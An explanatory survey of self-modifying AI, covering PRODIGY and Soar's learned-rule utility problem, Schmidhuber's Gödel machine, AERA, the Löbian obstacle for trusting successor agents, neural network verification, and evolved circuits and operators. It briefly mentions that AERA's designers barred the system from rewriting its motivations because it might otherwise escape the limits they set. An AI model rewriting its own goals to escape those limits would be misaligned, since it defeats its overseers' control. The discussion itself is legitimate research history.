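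Chunking is a form of explanation-based learning, in which a program explains why something happened in one example and keeps only the conditions that the explanation used. A chunk can be wrong if the reasoning it came from was wrong. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995) points out that a subgoal may include inductive steps, which go beyond what the facts imply, and that the resulting chunk includes those steps.

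PRODIGY, a planning program, used explanation-based learning to decide where to search. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), which assesses Steven Minton's book on the system, lists four kinds of decision PRODIGY made: which partial plan to extend, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to apply it to. After solving a problem, PRODIGY picked out instructive decisions and used its theory of the domain to prove why each had succeeded, failed or interfered with another goal. It then turned each proof into a control rule that selected, rejected or preferred an option.

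Suppose the task is to stack block A on block B and block B on block C. A planner that puts A on B first has to take it off again, because it can't move B with something on top. This explanation doesn't depend on the colours of the blocks or on what else is on the table, so it yields a general rule to put B on C first whenever both goals are present.

### When a correct rule is a bad one

Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated the condition such a rule has to meet. The total benefit of applying it must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton's formula expresses this as an average for each decision:

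utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of matching it

The program spends time checking a learned rule whether or not the rule applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule saves 100 milliseconds of search when it applies, that it applies at one decision in 50, and that checking it takes 3 milliseconds at every decision. Its utility is 100 × 0.02 − 3 = −1 millisecond per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the rule applies 200 times and saves 20 seconds, but the checks take 30 seconds. The program is 10 seconds slower, even though anyone could read the rule and it guided the search well all 200 times.

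If the same rule, with its wording unchanged, applied at one decision in 20, it would save 2 milliseconds per decision. How often it applies depends on the problems that arrive, and how much it saves depends partly on the program's other rules, since two rules that have the same effect can't both save the same search. Learning can therefore make a program slower even if everything it learns is true, which is known as the utility problem.

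Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, warned that control knowledge learned this way may not be useful in practice, and had PRODIGY evaluate its own rules. PRODIGY first simplified each new rule to make it faster to check, then monitored it during problem solving and discarded it if checking it took more time than it was estimated to save. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. Minton had proved that the learning algorithm produced correct rules, so most of the discarded rules were presumably correct but saved too little time to justify checking them.

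Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. He generated random problems and ran the program in three phases. It learned rules from selected training problems, evaluated the rules' utility during a settling period, and then attempted test problems of increasing difficulty. PRODIGY ran two to three times as fast with its learned rules as without them, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Minton also found that simplification and utility analysis were each critical to this performance.

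PRODIGY therefore modified itself a good deal by choosing, writing, testing and deleting its own control rules, but it depended on people for some of the hard parts. Minton arranged the training problems from easy to difficult because complicated examples produced poor rules, and the simplification step relied on domain-specific knowledge. Zito-Wolf also noted that useless rules could be credited with some of the savings from useful ones, causing the utility monitor to misjudge both.

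Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, found that experience mattered less than it seemed. His program STATIC matched PRODIGY's performance in all of Minton's problem spaces by analysing the definition of each space, without working through any training problems. That is a point in favour of transparent representations, since a program could get the same improvement just by analysing the rules of the domain. However, Etzioni's theory predicts this result only for some problem spaces, and it took experiments to confirm it.

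### Five chunks that made Soar four times slower

In PRODIGY, Minton's learned rules were meant to shorten the search, but checking them also took time. Tambe and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem in Soar, where checking a handful of learned rules could take more time than learning had saved.

They ran eight small tasks before and after chunking and measured how many actions Soar's rules carried out and how long matching took per action. Chunking reduced the number of actions at least fivefold in every task. In four tasks, total matching time fell as well, by a factor of about ten in the best case, a set of syllogisms. In the other four, matching took so much longer per action that the total did not fall. The worst result was on a magic-square puzzle, where Soar had learned just five chunks. It needed 6.6 times fewer actions, but matching took about 25 times as long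 for each one, so total matching time rose fourfold.

These four were the only such tasks anyone had found among the several dozen in the Soar project's history, so chunks that were slow to match were rare. In the grid task, for example, Soar has to travel between two points four steps apart. In the simplified analysis, the matcher considers four neighbouring points at each step, making 16 partial matches for the whole journey. The chunk Soar learns amounts to "if a path of four links joins the current position to the destination, prefer the first step along that path". This rule is correct for every such pair of points.

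The matcher, however, has to find every way of satisfying a rule, and it can't use heuristics to narrow the search. To check this one chunk, it traces all the paths of up to four links that leave the current position:

4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches

The chunk does in one step what used to take four. It condenses a well-guided search into a single rule, but that rule omits the guidance used in the original search.

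The order in which the matcher checks a rule's conditions also had a large effect on speed, although it doesn't change what the rule means. When the researchers computed the best possible order, actions in the four slow tasks became two to three times faster. But finding the best order for one rule could take up to an hour, which was too slow for a running system.

Adding a rule that is readable and valid by itself can therefore still have side effects, as changing a neural network's weights can. The researchers had to time the whole system to find out which tasks had slowed down. Because the chunks were readable, the researchers could then go through them condition by condition, count the partial matches and work out what was wrong.

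### A less expressive language

Their remedy was to restrict the language in which Soar's rules described the world. Originally, a grid point's "connected" attribute could have four values, and the matcher had to try each one. They then allowed each attribute only one value, so a point had one neighbour called "up", one called "right" and so on. The chunk for the same journey now specified a particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and needed only four partial matches.

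It was also much less general. A path of four links can end at 25 different positions, so covering them all takes 25 chunks, which together need 100 partial matches. That is still fewer than the general chunk's 340, and the gap grows quickly with path length. By the paper's formulas, a single general chunk for paths of ten links would need 1,398,100 partial matches, while the 121 specific chunks that replace it would need 1,210 in total.

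Tambe and colleagues then timed the tasks with both kinds of representation. They hand-picked extra practice problems where the new chunks were less general, until Soar had learned enough to cover the same situations. The times below are in seconds.

| Task | Original, before chunking | Original, after | Restricted, before chunking | Restricted, after | Chunks learned, original / restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
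| Eight-puzzle | 28.7 | 34.6 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 11 / 86 |
| 2-Queens | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3 / 3 |
| Grid | 23.4 | 12.7 | 19.8 | 3.1 | 17 / 142 |
| Magic square | 13.9 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 2.7 | 5 / 5 |

These are total running times, and by that measure chunking sped up the grid task even in its original form. The restricted version was still about four times faster after learning, even though it had more than eight times as many chunks.

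As in EURISKO, a person rescued the program's learning by redesigning the representation. Soar was in a worse position than EURISKO to do this for itself because it could not read its own rules, although Tambe could. It could access the facts in working memory and use any rule that matched them, but the rules were compiled code that it could not inspect.

Soar could not fix the slowdown by deleting or simplifying its learned rules, called chunks, because it could not reason about which ones to change, and chunking only ever added rules. The researchers could have built in a fixed cost-benefit test, rather like PRODIGY's, but they objected to any built-in mechanism that Soar had to follow and that might not contain the knowledge needed for a new situation. A time limit on matching might interrupt a rule just when Soar needed it to control an external device. They also refused to rely on a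 user to remove bad chunks, because they wanted a system that could manage on its own.

In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom noted that earlier methods of simplifying or filtering rules could not guarantee that a rule would need no more computation than the problem solving it replaced. Restricting attributes limited the computation but reduced expressiveness, so they looked for a guarantee in the learning procedure instead.

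### A hundred thousand rules

Even if each rule takes little computation to match, a system may acquire too many of them. In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, Doorenbos (1993) studied several systems that learned on this scale, including one that learned 113,938 rules, then a record for any AI system. The standard matching algorithms, Rete and Treat, did not scale well, partly because each change to working memory affected more rules as the number of rules grew.

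Rete stores partial matches so that it doesn't have to start again whenever a fact changes, but some of this work is wasted. If a rule needs an urgent message and a free driver, and there are no urgent messages, Rete still updates the rule each time a driver becomes free. Doorenbos's solution, called unlinking, disconnects that part of the rule until an urgent message arrives. His first version couldn't do the reverse, which would be to ignore new messages until a driver is free. It removed nearly all the slowdown in a system called Dispatcher, but another system, Assembler, still slowed down severely.

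*Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) added the other direction, so that the system could also skip pointless updates about messages when there were no drivers. The two kinds of unlinking can interfere with each other, and Doorenbos proved that his way of combining them minimized the interference. With both in place, five of his seven test systems learned over 100,000 rules without matching slowing down significantly. This weakens the case that a growing collection of rules will slow a system down, although two of the seven did not meet that standard.

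Learned rules can also affect the quality of a program's solutions. In *On the Masking Effect*, Tambe and Rosenbloom describe how a learned rule can supply an acceptable solution so quickly that the program never finds the better one its original search could have produced. For example, the program might reuse a stored route that is valid but longer than necessary. A test that measured only running time would count this as an improvement.

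### What stayed fixed

Soar could change its learned content but not its learning procedure or its matcher, which people had to change. As an experiment, Tambe and colleagues altered chunking so that certain conditions no longer entered the chunks, and Doorenbos rewrote the matching algorithm. Soar's knowledge could not even interrupt a match that was taking too long. More chunks might help Soar reach its next solution sooner, but it would turn that solution into a rule in exactly the same way, so this is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. PRODIGY could evaluate its rules but could not revise the method that produced them.

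Both kinds of learning were also limited in what they could add. Zito-Wolf observed that PRODIGY's control rules always had to follow from its existing theory of the domain and of itself. Learning could speed up its use of that theory but could not reveal errors or gaps in it.

The division of labour has changed little since. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes chunking in much the same terms, and reports that to make Soar learn procedures more like people do, researchers had to modify the architecture so that it learned a rule several times before using it. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) still presents chunking as the step that compiles the resolution of an impasse into a new rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) takes a newer approach, using language models to generate additional Soar rules from descriptions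 in ordinary language, though Soar's matcher still has to check them.

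## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

PRODIGY kept a learned rule if, after some use, the rule seemed to save more time than it took to check. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design with a much stricter standard, though nobody has yet built a useful version. The machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, can rewrite any part of its own software, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will improve its performance over the rest of its run.

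### A solver and a proof searcher

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. It can be any ordinary reinforcement learner and doesn't have to be good at this. The proof searcher looks for code that would rewrite the machine's software, together with a proof that running this code is worthwhile. The rewrite can replace the solver, the proof searcher or both.

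The proofs start from axioms that the designers put into the initial software. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, these describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the cost of each instruction and action, and which inputs count as rewards
- whatever the designers know or assume about the environment
- the initial software itself, bit by bit
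- the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward from now until the machine's life ends

Schmidhuber points out that a program can print its own text, so software can contain a full description of itself without circularity.

The searcher builds its proofs with six instructions. Five of them respectively add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete an old theorem, propose a rewrite, and check whether the search has succeeded. None of these five can add an invalid step. The sixth reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. This instruction needs safeguards because some parts of memory change while the machine is reading them. For example, a counter that goes up with every instruction will change before the machine finishes reading it.

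### The target theorem

The search succeeds when the machine proves a "target theorem" about some moment t in the near future:

expected utility if it switches at t > expected utility if it does not switch at t

The theorem refers to a future moment t because checking the proof takes time. If t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and then runs the rewrite.

Not switching means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes any better rewrites that the searcher would find later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. One rewrite would delete the proof searcher and use the freed computing time to earn 12 points an hour, or 12,000 in total. If the searcher would otherwise find a way to earn 15 points an hour after another 100 hours, waiting is worth 1,000 + 13,500 = 14,500 points. The target theorem for the first rewrite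 is then false, even though that rewrite would improve on the current 10 points an hour. If the better rewrite would take 700 hours to find, waiting is worth only 7,000 + 4,500 = 11,500 points, and the machine should switch now.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is based on this comparison. If the designers can state the utility function formally and the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for its searcher to find an alternative. The same reasoning applies to replacing the proof searcher itself, where the machine has to take into account all the later rewrites that the new searcher would lead to. In theory, this is full recursive self-improvement, which Soar and PRODIGY never attempted.

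In the theorem, however, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what the machine's own searcher would find, so a mediocre rewrite can qualify if the searcher is poor. The axioms can also be consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other, and still describe the hardware or the environment incorrectly. The machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

### Why nobody has built a useful one

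Finding proofs takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. He proved that, as the proofs get harder, this method takes at most a constant factor longer than the best such program would. But the constant can be enormous. Suppose the programming language has 8 instructions, and the right program is 10 instructions long and finishes in about a thousand steps. The search could take roughly 2 trillion steps, or 37 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the right program were 20 instructions long and finished just as quickly, the search could take 75,000 years. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow one to find the proof for that replacement.

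Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, writes in his notes on the design that assuming a searcher that can compute expected utility almost feels like cheating. Schmidhuber answers that a proof only needs to show that making a change has higher expected utility than not making it, without computing either value. For instance, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines may be provably worth the short time it takes to install the change.

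Many useful changes, though, may have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will have to ignore some good rewrites. Schmidhuber is not worried by this because, if a rewrite's benefit can't be proved, people can't do much about it either. But people have improved programs without proofs. Lenat had no proof that splitting EURISKO's heuristics into small slots would help, but he tried it after years of failures, and it worked. The much later Darwin Gödel Machine drops the requirement for proof and tests its changes instead.

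The axioms also have to describe an uncertain world. Whether a stricter loan rule makes a bank more money depends on who applies next year, which nobody can deduce from the bank's software. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a proof-based agent has to assume prior probabilities for the environments it might be in. Because those probabilities are arbitrary, its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Proofs in pure mathematics do not have this weakness, so a Gödel machine would be most reliable when proving that two pieces of code always give the same output, which is much like what an optimizing compiler does.

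### Sleight

Work on a real machine was under way by the time of Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, described his progress two years later in an interview, MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). (MIRI is the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.)

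Steunebrink had built a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the record of which routines are in progress. Sleight divides execution into tiny blocks and lets a program examine itself between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, that gave a program about 50 million opportunities a second to examine itself. A program could easily cripple itself with its own changes, but it could not crash the virtual machine it ran on.

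He considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on a formal description of how Sleight runs programs, which a proof searcher would need as axioms. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. Sleight made it easy for a program to access and overwrite its own code, but it didn't make the effects of a change easier to predict.

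Steunebrink was not too optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and leave it to run. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, with regular tests and corrections. As a hedge, he was also working on such a system.

### AERA

That other system was AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues designed it to start from a small "seed" of code and write most of the rest itself (*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2013). As it runs, it continually adds and deletes components without requiring a proof first. It also keeps learning new models of itself and its environment, and it discounts components that perform poorly.

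AERA's designers assumed that a real system never has enough knowledge, time or memory, so they expected it to make its best effort and did not promise optimal behaviour. They required its architecture to be represented in a "semantically transparent" form so that the system could analyse and rewrite its own structure. They also prevented the system from changing some parts, including the part that manages its motivations, because a system that could rewrite its motivations might escape the limits they had set. Lenat had eventually protected part of EURISKO's code for a similar reason.

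Nivel and colleagues report that a prototype used observation to learn the complicated real-world task of holding real-time conversations with people through more than one channel of communication. This is much more than any Gödel machine has done. The result shows that a readable system can acquire useful learned content by trial and observation. However, learning to hold a conversation is not in itself evidence of recursive self-improvement.

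### The Löbian obstacle

Steunebrink also mentioned a logical problem that a Gödel machine might run into. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described it that year in the paper "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle".

Suppose a system acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe, and it is about to build a faster successor that will follow the same policy with the same axioms. The first system can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will face new situations. It therefore needs a guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine rewriting its own code needs the same guarantee, and that it can't give one even for the reasoning it already uses.

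The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any system at least as strong as standard arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then X".
2. If T proves L, then T can also verify that it has proved L. Putting these together gives a proof of X. So T can show that if it proves L, it proves X.
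3. We assumed that T proves "if T proves X, then X". Combining this with step 2, T can show that if it proves L, then X.
4. That is L itself, so T has now proved L.
5. T can verify this proof too, so it has proved X.

Now let X be "driving off the cliff is safe". If T could prove that every action it proves safe is safe, it would prove "if T proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that driving off the cliff is safe. It would prove every other action safe in the same way, so it would be useless. More generally, a consistent T can't prove that everything it proves is true, because it would then prove that 0 = 1.

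Readable code does not by itself let a system trust its successor, even if the successor is an exact copy and the system knows every line of its code.

The obstacle also makes it harder to prove that a faster proof searcher is useful, which is Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof. A faster searcher helps mainly by finding later rewrites sooner, and that is good only if those rewrites are good. Proving that they are good in general seems to require the guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out. The machine might avoid needing that guarantee by proving some other benefit, such as more computing time for the solver.

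A system can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, which the first system can prove sound. But each later successor then needs even weaker axioms, so the systems get steadily worse at reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that a solution for a self-modifying machine could amount to limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two new logics that avoid the problem.

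These are partial remedies, because a system that can consistently reason about its successor still has to find the proofs. A system that relies on tests doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but its tests may miss something. An opaque system would also have the problem of checking what its successor's goals are.

### Proofs about neural networks

The solver in Schmidhuber's design can contain a neural network. The network's weights are numbers in the machine's memory, so a rewrite can change them like any other part of the software. For a network as small as the one in the earlier loan example, a little algebra is enough to prove what a change to the weights will do.

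An annual competition between verification tools is the best guide to what people can prove about larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem specifies a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs. The claim might be that the network's label for a certain image stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of the full brightness range. The tool has to prove the claim or find a counterexample within a time limit.

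A simple method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The original loan network computes h1 = 2·income + debt and h2 = income + debt, and approves if 4·h1 − 7·h2 is at least zero. Suppose we want to prove that it approves everyone with an income of 38 to 40 and a debt of 10 to 11. Then h1 is between 86 and 91 and h2 is between 48 and 51, so the score is at least 4·86 − 7·51 = −13. This bound doesn't rule out a refusal, even though the true score, income minus 3 times debt, is never below 5. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, which no single applicant can have.

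Dividing each range into quarters gives 16 boxes, and the lowest score the method finds in any of them is 0.5, which completes the proof. But the same division for an image with 3,072 input numbers would need 4 to the power of 3,072 boxes. The tool that won the competition, α,β-CROWN, tracks what the units have in common and would solve the loan example immediately. Non-linear units make its bounds loose too, so it still has to split hard problems into cases.

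It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five sets of problems show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
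| Image classifiers with a short time limit | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The collision-avoidance problems once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The image generators are much larger but have only five inputs, each restricted to a small range, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

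The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, whereas many language models have billions. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are so difficult to verify at full size that one set of problems used two image transformers with only a few layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. In another set, about detecting certain kinds of questions to chatbots, a language model first converted each sentence into numbers, but the proofs covered only the classifier that read those numbers, which had about 4,000 parameters.

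Even for a very large network, a proof of this kind would show only that an output stays within bounds for a certain range of inputs. That is far short of a Gödel machine's target theorem, which has to show that new weights will earn more reward over the rest of the machine's life. Symbolic programs have the same problem, since nobody could have proved in advance which of EURISKO's heuristics would win a tournament. The old claim has better support for narrower properties. Ladner and colleagues describe a broad and successful literature on verifying conventionally designed systems, while the verification of neural networks remains an open problem.

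The organisers also recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. They would eventually like to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check, as a Gödel machine's searcher would have to.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. Its two developers built it over two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's language model Claude. The networks in the competition were all far smaller than Claude. Claude could still help write one of the best programs for checking networks, even though its own workings are opaque.

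## An evolved circuit nobody could explain, and evolution that adjusts itself

A Gödel machine must prove that a change will help before making it, while an evolutionary algorithm only has to score the result afterwards. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit and showed how strange the results can be.

In the experiment described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. Each cell normally works as a logic gate and can exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits determined what they did.

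The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the input, but Thompson didn't supply one. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm itself was fairly ordinary:

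1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and score the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged. Make 49 more from high-ranking parents, combining two parents 70% of the time and changing an average of 2.7 bits in each child.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new strings.

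The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000. The run took about 250,000 tests at five seconds each, or two weeks, during which he worked on something else.

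His earlier experiments failed because he had checked only whether the output counted as high or low, so small improvements did not raise the score.

### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. About half had no wired path to the output. He had a program hold randomly chosen cells at a constant value and undo the change whenever performance dropped, which reduced the working circuit to 32 cells. But some cells with no path to the output also mattered. Holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse, although none of its neighbours used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected the others through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

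The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. The chip had been at about 31 °C during the run, give or take 5 degrees. When Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out occasionally. Opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening cooled it to 23.5 °C, which caused problems with the other tone. When he loaded the best design onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

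He could repair this without understanding it. Another member of the final population already came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new corner, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much of how the circuit worked. The output changed only when the input voltage fell, and it settled on the right value within 200 nanoseconds. When the voltage fell, one part of the circuit began to oscillate in a way that depended on the length of the preceding pulse. Two other parts turned these oscillations into a steady output. The unconnected cells were next to the wires joining these parts and apparently fine-tuned the delays along them.

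They could not explain how the chip retained the length of the pulse, because they found no activity in the circuit while the pulse lasted. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect.

They also went back to the first ancestor that responded to the difference between the tones. It differed from its immediate predecessor only in details that don't appear on a logic diagram, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use. An engineer reading the diagram would have expected these changes to do nothing.

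This is strong evidence that an evolved design can be hard to change deliberately. However, much of the difficulty came from the freedom Thompson gave the search. Engineers divide a circuit into modules and limit how the modules can interact, so they can understand each one separately. Thompson deliberately left out such restrictions to find out what the silicon could do without them. A search limited to conventional digital designs would probably have produced a circuit that was easier to understand, though perhaps larger.

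Partial understanding also provided evidence of long-term reliability that a few seconds of testing could not. Thompson and Layzell showed that each high pulse reset the circuit to a fixed logic state, so it was very unlikely to start misbehaving after working properly for a long time.

### The product and the process

Suppose someone wants to separate 2 kHz from 3 kHz. The existing circuit's output changes gradually between about 1.6 and 4.5 kHz, and nobody knows which bits to change to narrow that range. The obvious solution is to put the new tones in the test and run the algorithm again.

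Thompson's circuit is evidence about whether anyone can deliberately redesign something that evolved, but not about whether an evolutionary process can improve itself, because Thompson chose the mutation rate, population size and scoring method himself, and none of them changed during the run.

He could have used a second evolutionary algorithm to choose those settings, but each test would have required a complete run. Twenty generations of 50 settings would require 1,000 runs, which would take 38 years on one chip at two weeks each. Letting the settings evolve along with the candidates takes much less time.

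Evolution strategies, which engineers in Germany began developing in the 1960s, do this with a single number. They usually search for the best values for a list of measurements, such as the dimensions of a nozzle. Each candidate also carries a step size, σ, which controls how far its children tend to land from it. A child's step size changes first:

σ' = σ·exp(τ·N(0,1))

Here N(0,1) is a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and τ is a constant that controls how quickly step sizes change. The exponential keeps the step size positive and makes it as likely to double as to halve. The child then moves by its new step size multiplied by a second random draw.

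Suppose there is only one measurement, it starts at 100, and its ideal value is 0. The algorithm doesn't know the ideal value, only that some candidates score better than others. Let σ start at 4 and τ be 0.5, and let each parent have four children, of which only the best survives. With invented draws, two generations might look like this:

| Generation | First draw | New step size | Second draw | New position |
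|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | −1.0 | **91.9** |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 102.7 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 3.3 | −1.2 | 96.1 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 13.3 | −0.9 | **80.0** |
| 2 | 1.2 | 14.7 | 0.7 | 102.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 85.0 |
| 2 | −1.3 | 4.2 | −0.6 | 89.4 |

The survivors' step size has more than tripled, from 4 to 13.3, although the algorithm scored only their positions. When the goal is far away, the best child is usually one that took a long step in the right direction, and it passes that step size on to its children. A long step can also go the wrong way, as it did for the child at 102.2, but that child left no descendants.

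The advantage reverses close to the goal. From a position of 1, a child with a step size of 13.3 has a 6% chance of landing closer to 0, while a child with a step size of 1 has a 48% chance, so small steps spread. The order of the two draws also matters, because a child that moved before changing its step size would pass on a step size it had never used.

This changes the learning procedure as well as the learned content and makes later improvements come faster, so it counts as recursive self-improvement in a very limited sense. It happens without any person or part of the system understanding why one step size is better than another. The gains are limited because each position has a best possible step size. The formula that changes the step size, including τ, stays as the programmer wrote it.

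### Evolving the operators

A more ambitious system would evolve how it makes changes, not just how large they are. In genetic programming, which evolves programs, each candidate is often a tree of operations. New programs usually come from crossover, which cuts a branch from one tree and grafts it onto another. A programmer normally writes this operator and leaves it unchanged. In his 1987 diploma thesis, long before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber suggested applying genetic programming to itself, so that the programs that modify other programs would evolve too.

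In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds (2001) tested a version of this idea with two populations. One contained candidate solutions to a problem, and the other contained operators that each took two solutions and produced a new one. The operators were also written as trees, with instructions such as "move up a branch" and "substitute this branch for that one". An operator's score depended on how the new solution's score compared with those of the originals.

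Edmonds's first trials failed because the operators quickly made the solutions too similar. To investigate, he applied 200 random operators to a population of 10,000 solutions. The average score rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, but the standard deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Operators equivalent to the conventional cut and graft lowered scores by about 2% on average but preserved variety well. An operator that usually does slight harm can still be valuable if it occasionally produces a much better solution, so judging operators by their average improvement is misleading.

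Edmonds made several repairs himself. He removed from the operators' language the instructions that seemed to destroy variety. He also heavily discounted operators that merely copied a solution. These would otherwise have taken over, because most operators that changed a solution made it worse on average. EURISKO had a similar problem with H59, which reached a high rating without discovering anything.

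He then compared his method with ordinary genetic programming on a problem called parity. A program receives four true-or-false inputs and must return "true" when an odd number of them are true. This is easy to describe but hard to build from AND, OR and NOT, since flipping any input reverses the answer. Edmonds ran each method 14 times. These are the best runs:

| Method | Generations to a perfect solution | Evaluations |
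|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic programming | 93 | 55,800 |
| Evolved operators | 36 | 28,800 |

The best run with evolved operators needed about half as many evaluations, even after counting those used for the operators. But one run out of 14 is weak evidence of typical performance. Edmonds had also given the new method a ranking system that greatly magnified differences in score, which may explain part of the improvement.

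The advantage did not last, either. With evolved operators, scores climbed steadily and then stopped, while ordinary genetic programming kept improving, though more and more slowly. Some operators made the solutions larger and larger, which is known as bloat. There were more good solutions to the parity problem among larger trees, so growth helped at first, but it could slow the program severely. When Edmonds limited the depth of the trees to about 10, progress stopped after about 30 generations, as soon as the trees reached the limit. The operators then settled into combinations that did little more than copy.

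Edmonds concluded that the method was promising but much more brittle than ordinary genetic programming. Its top level was also fixed, because ten unchanging operators produced the new ones. He noted that another layer of evolving operators could replace these ten, but the layers would have to end in either a fixed set or a population that acted on itself. He doubted that the same operators would be best at modifying both solutions and operators.

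Lee Spector and Alan Robinson developed autoconstructive evolution, in which each program contains both the code that solves the problem and the code that makes its children. Because both are in the same program, with no separate population of operators, whatever changes the first can change the second. A program that solves the problem well but produces useless children soon has no surviving descendants.

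This requires a language in which random changes rarely produce a program that can't run. Spector's *Genetic Programming with Push* describes Push, a language designed for this purpose. It has almost no syntax, and its instructions pass data through stacks, one for each data type. For example, "3 5 + 2 *" adds 3 and 5, then multiplies by 2 to give 16. If a mutation deletes the 5, there is only one number to add when Push reaches the plus sign, so it skips that instruction, and the program still runs and returns 6. In most programming languages, deleting a number from that calculation would cause an error.

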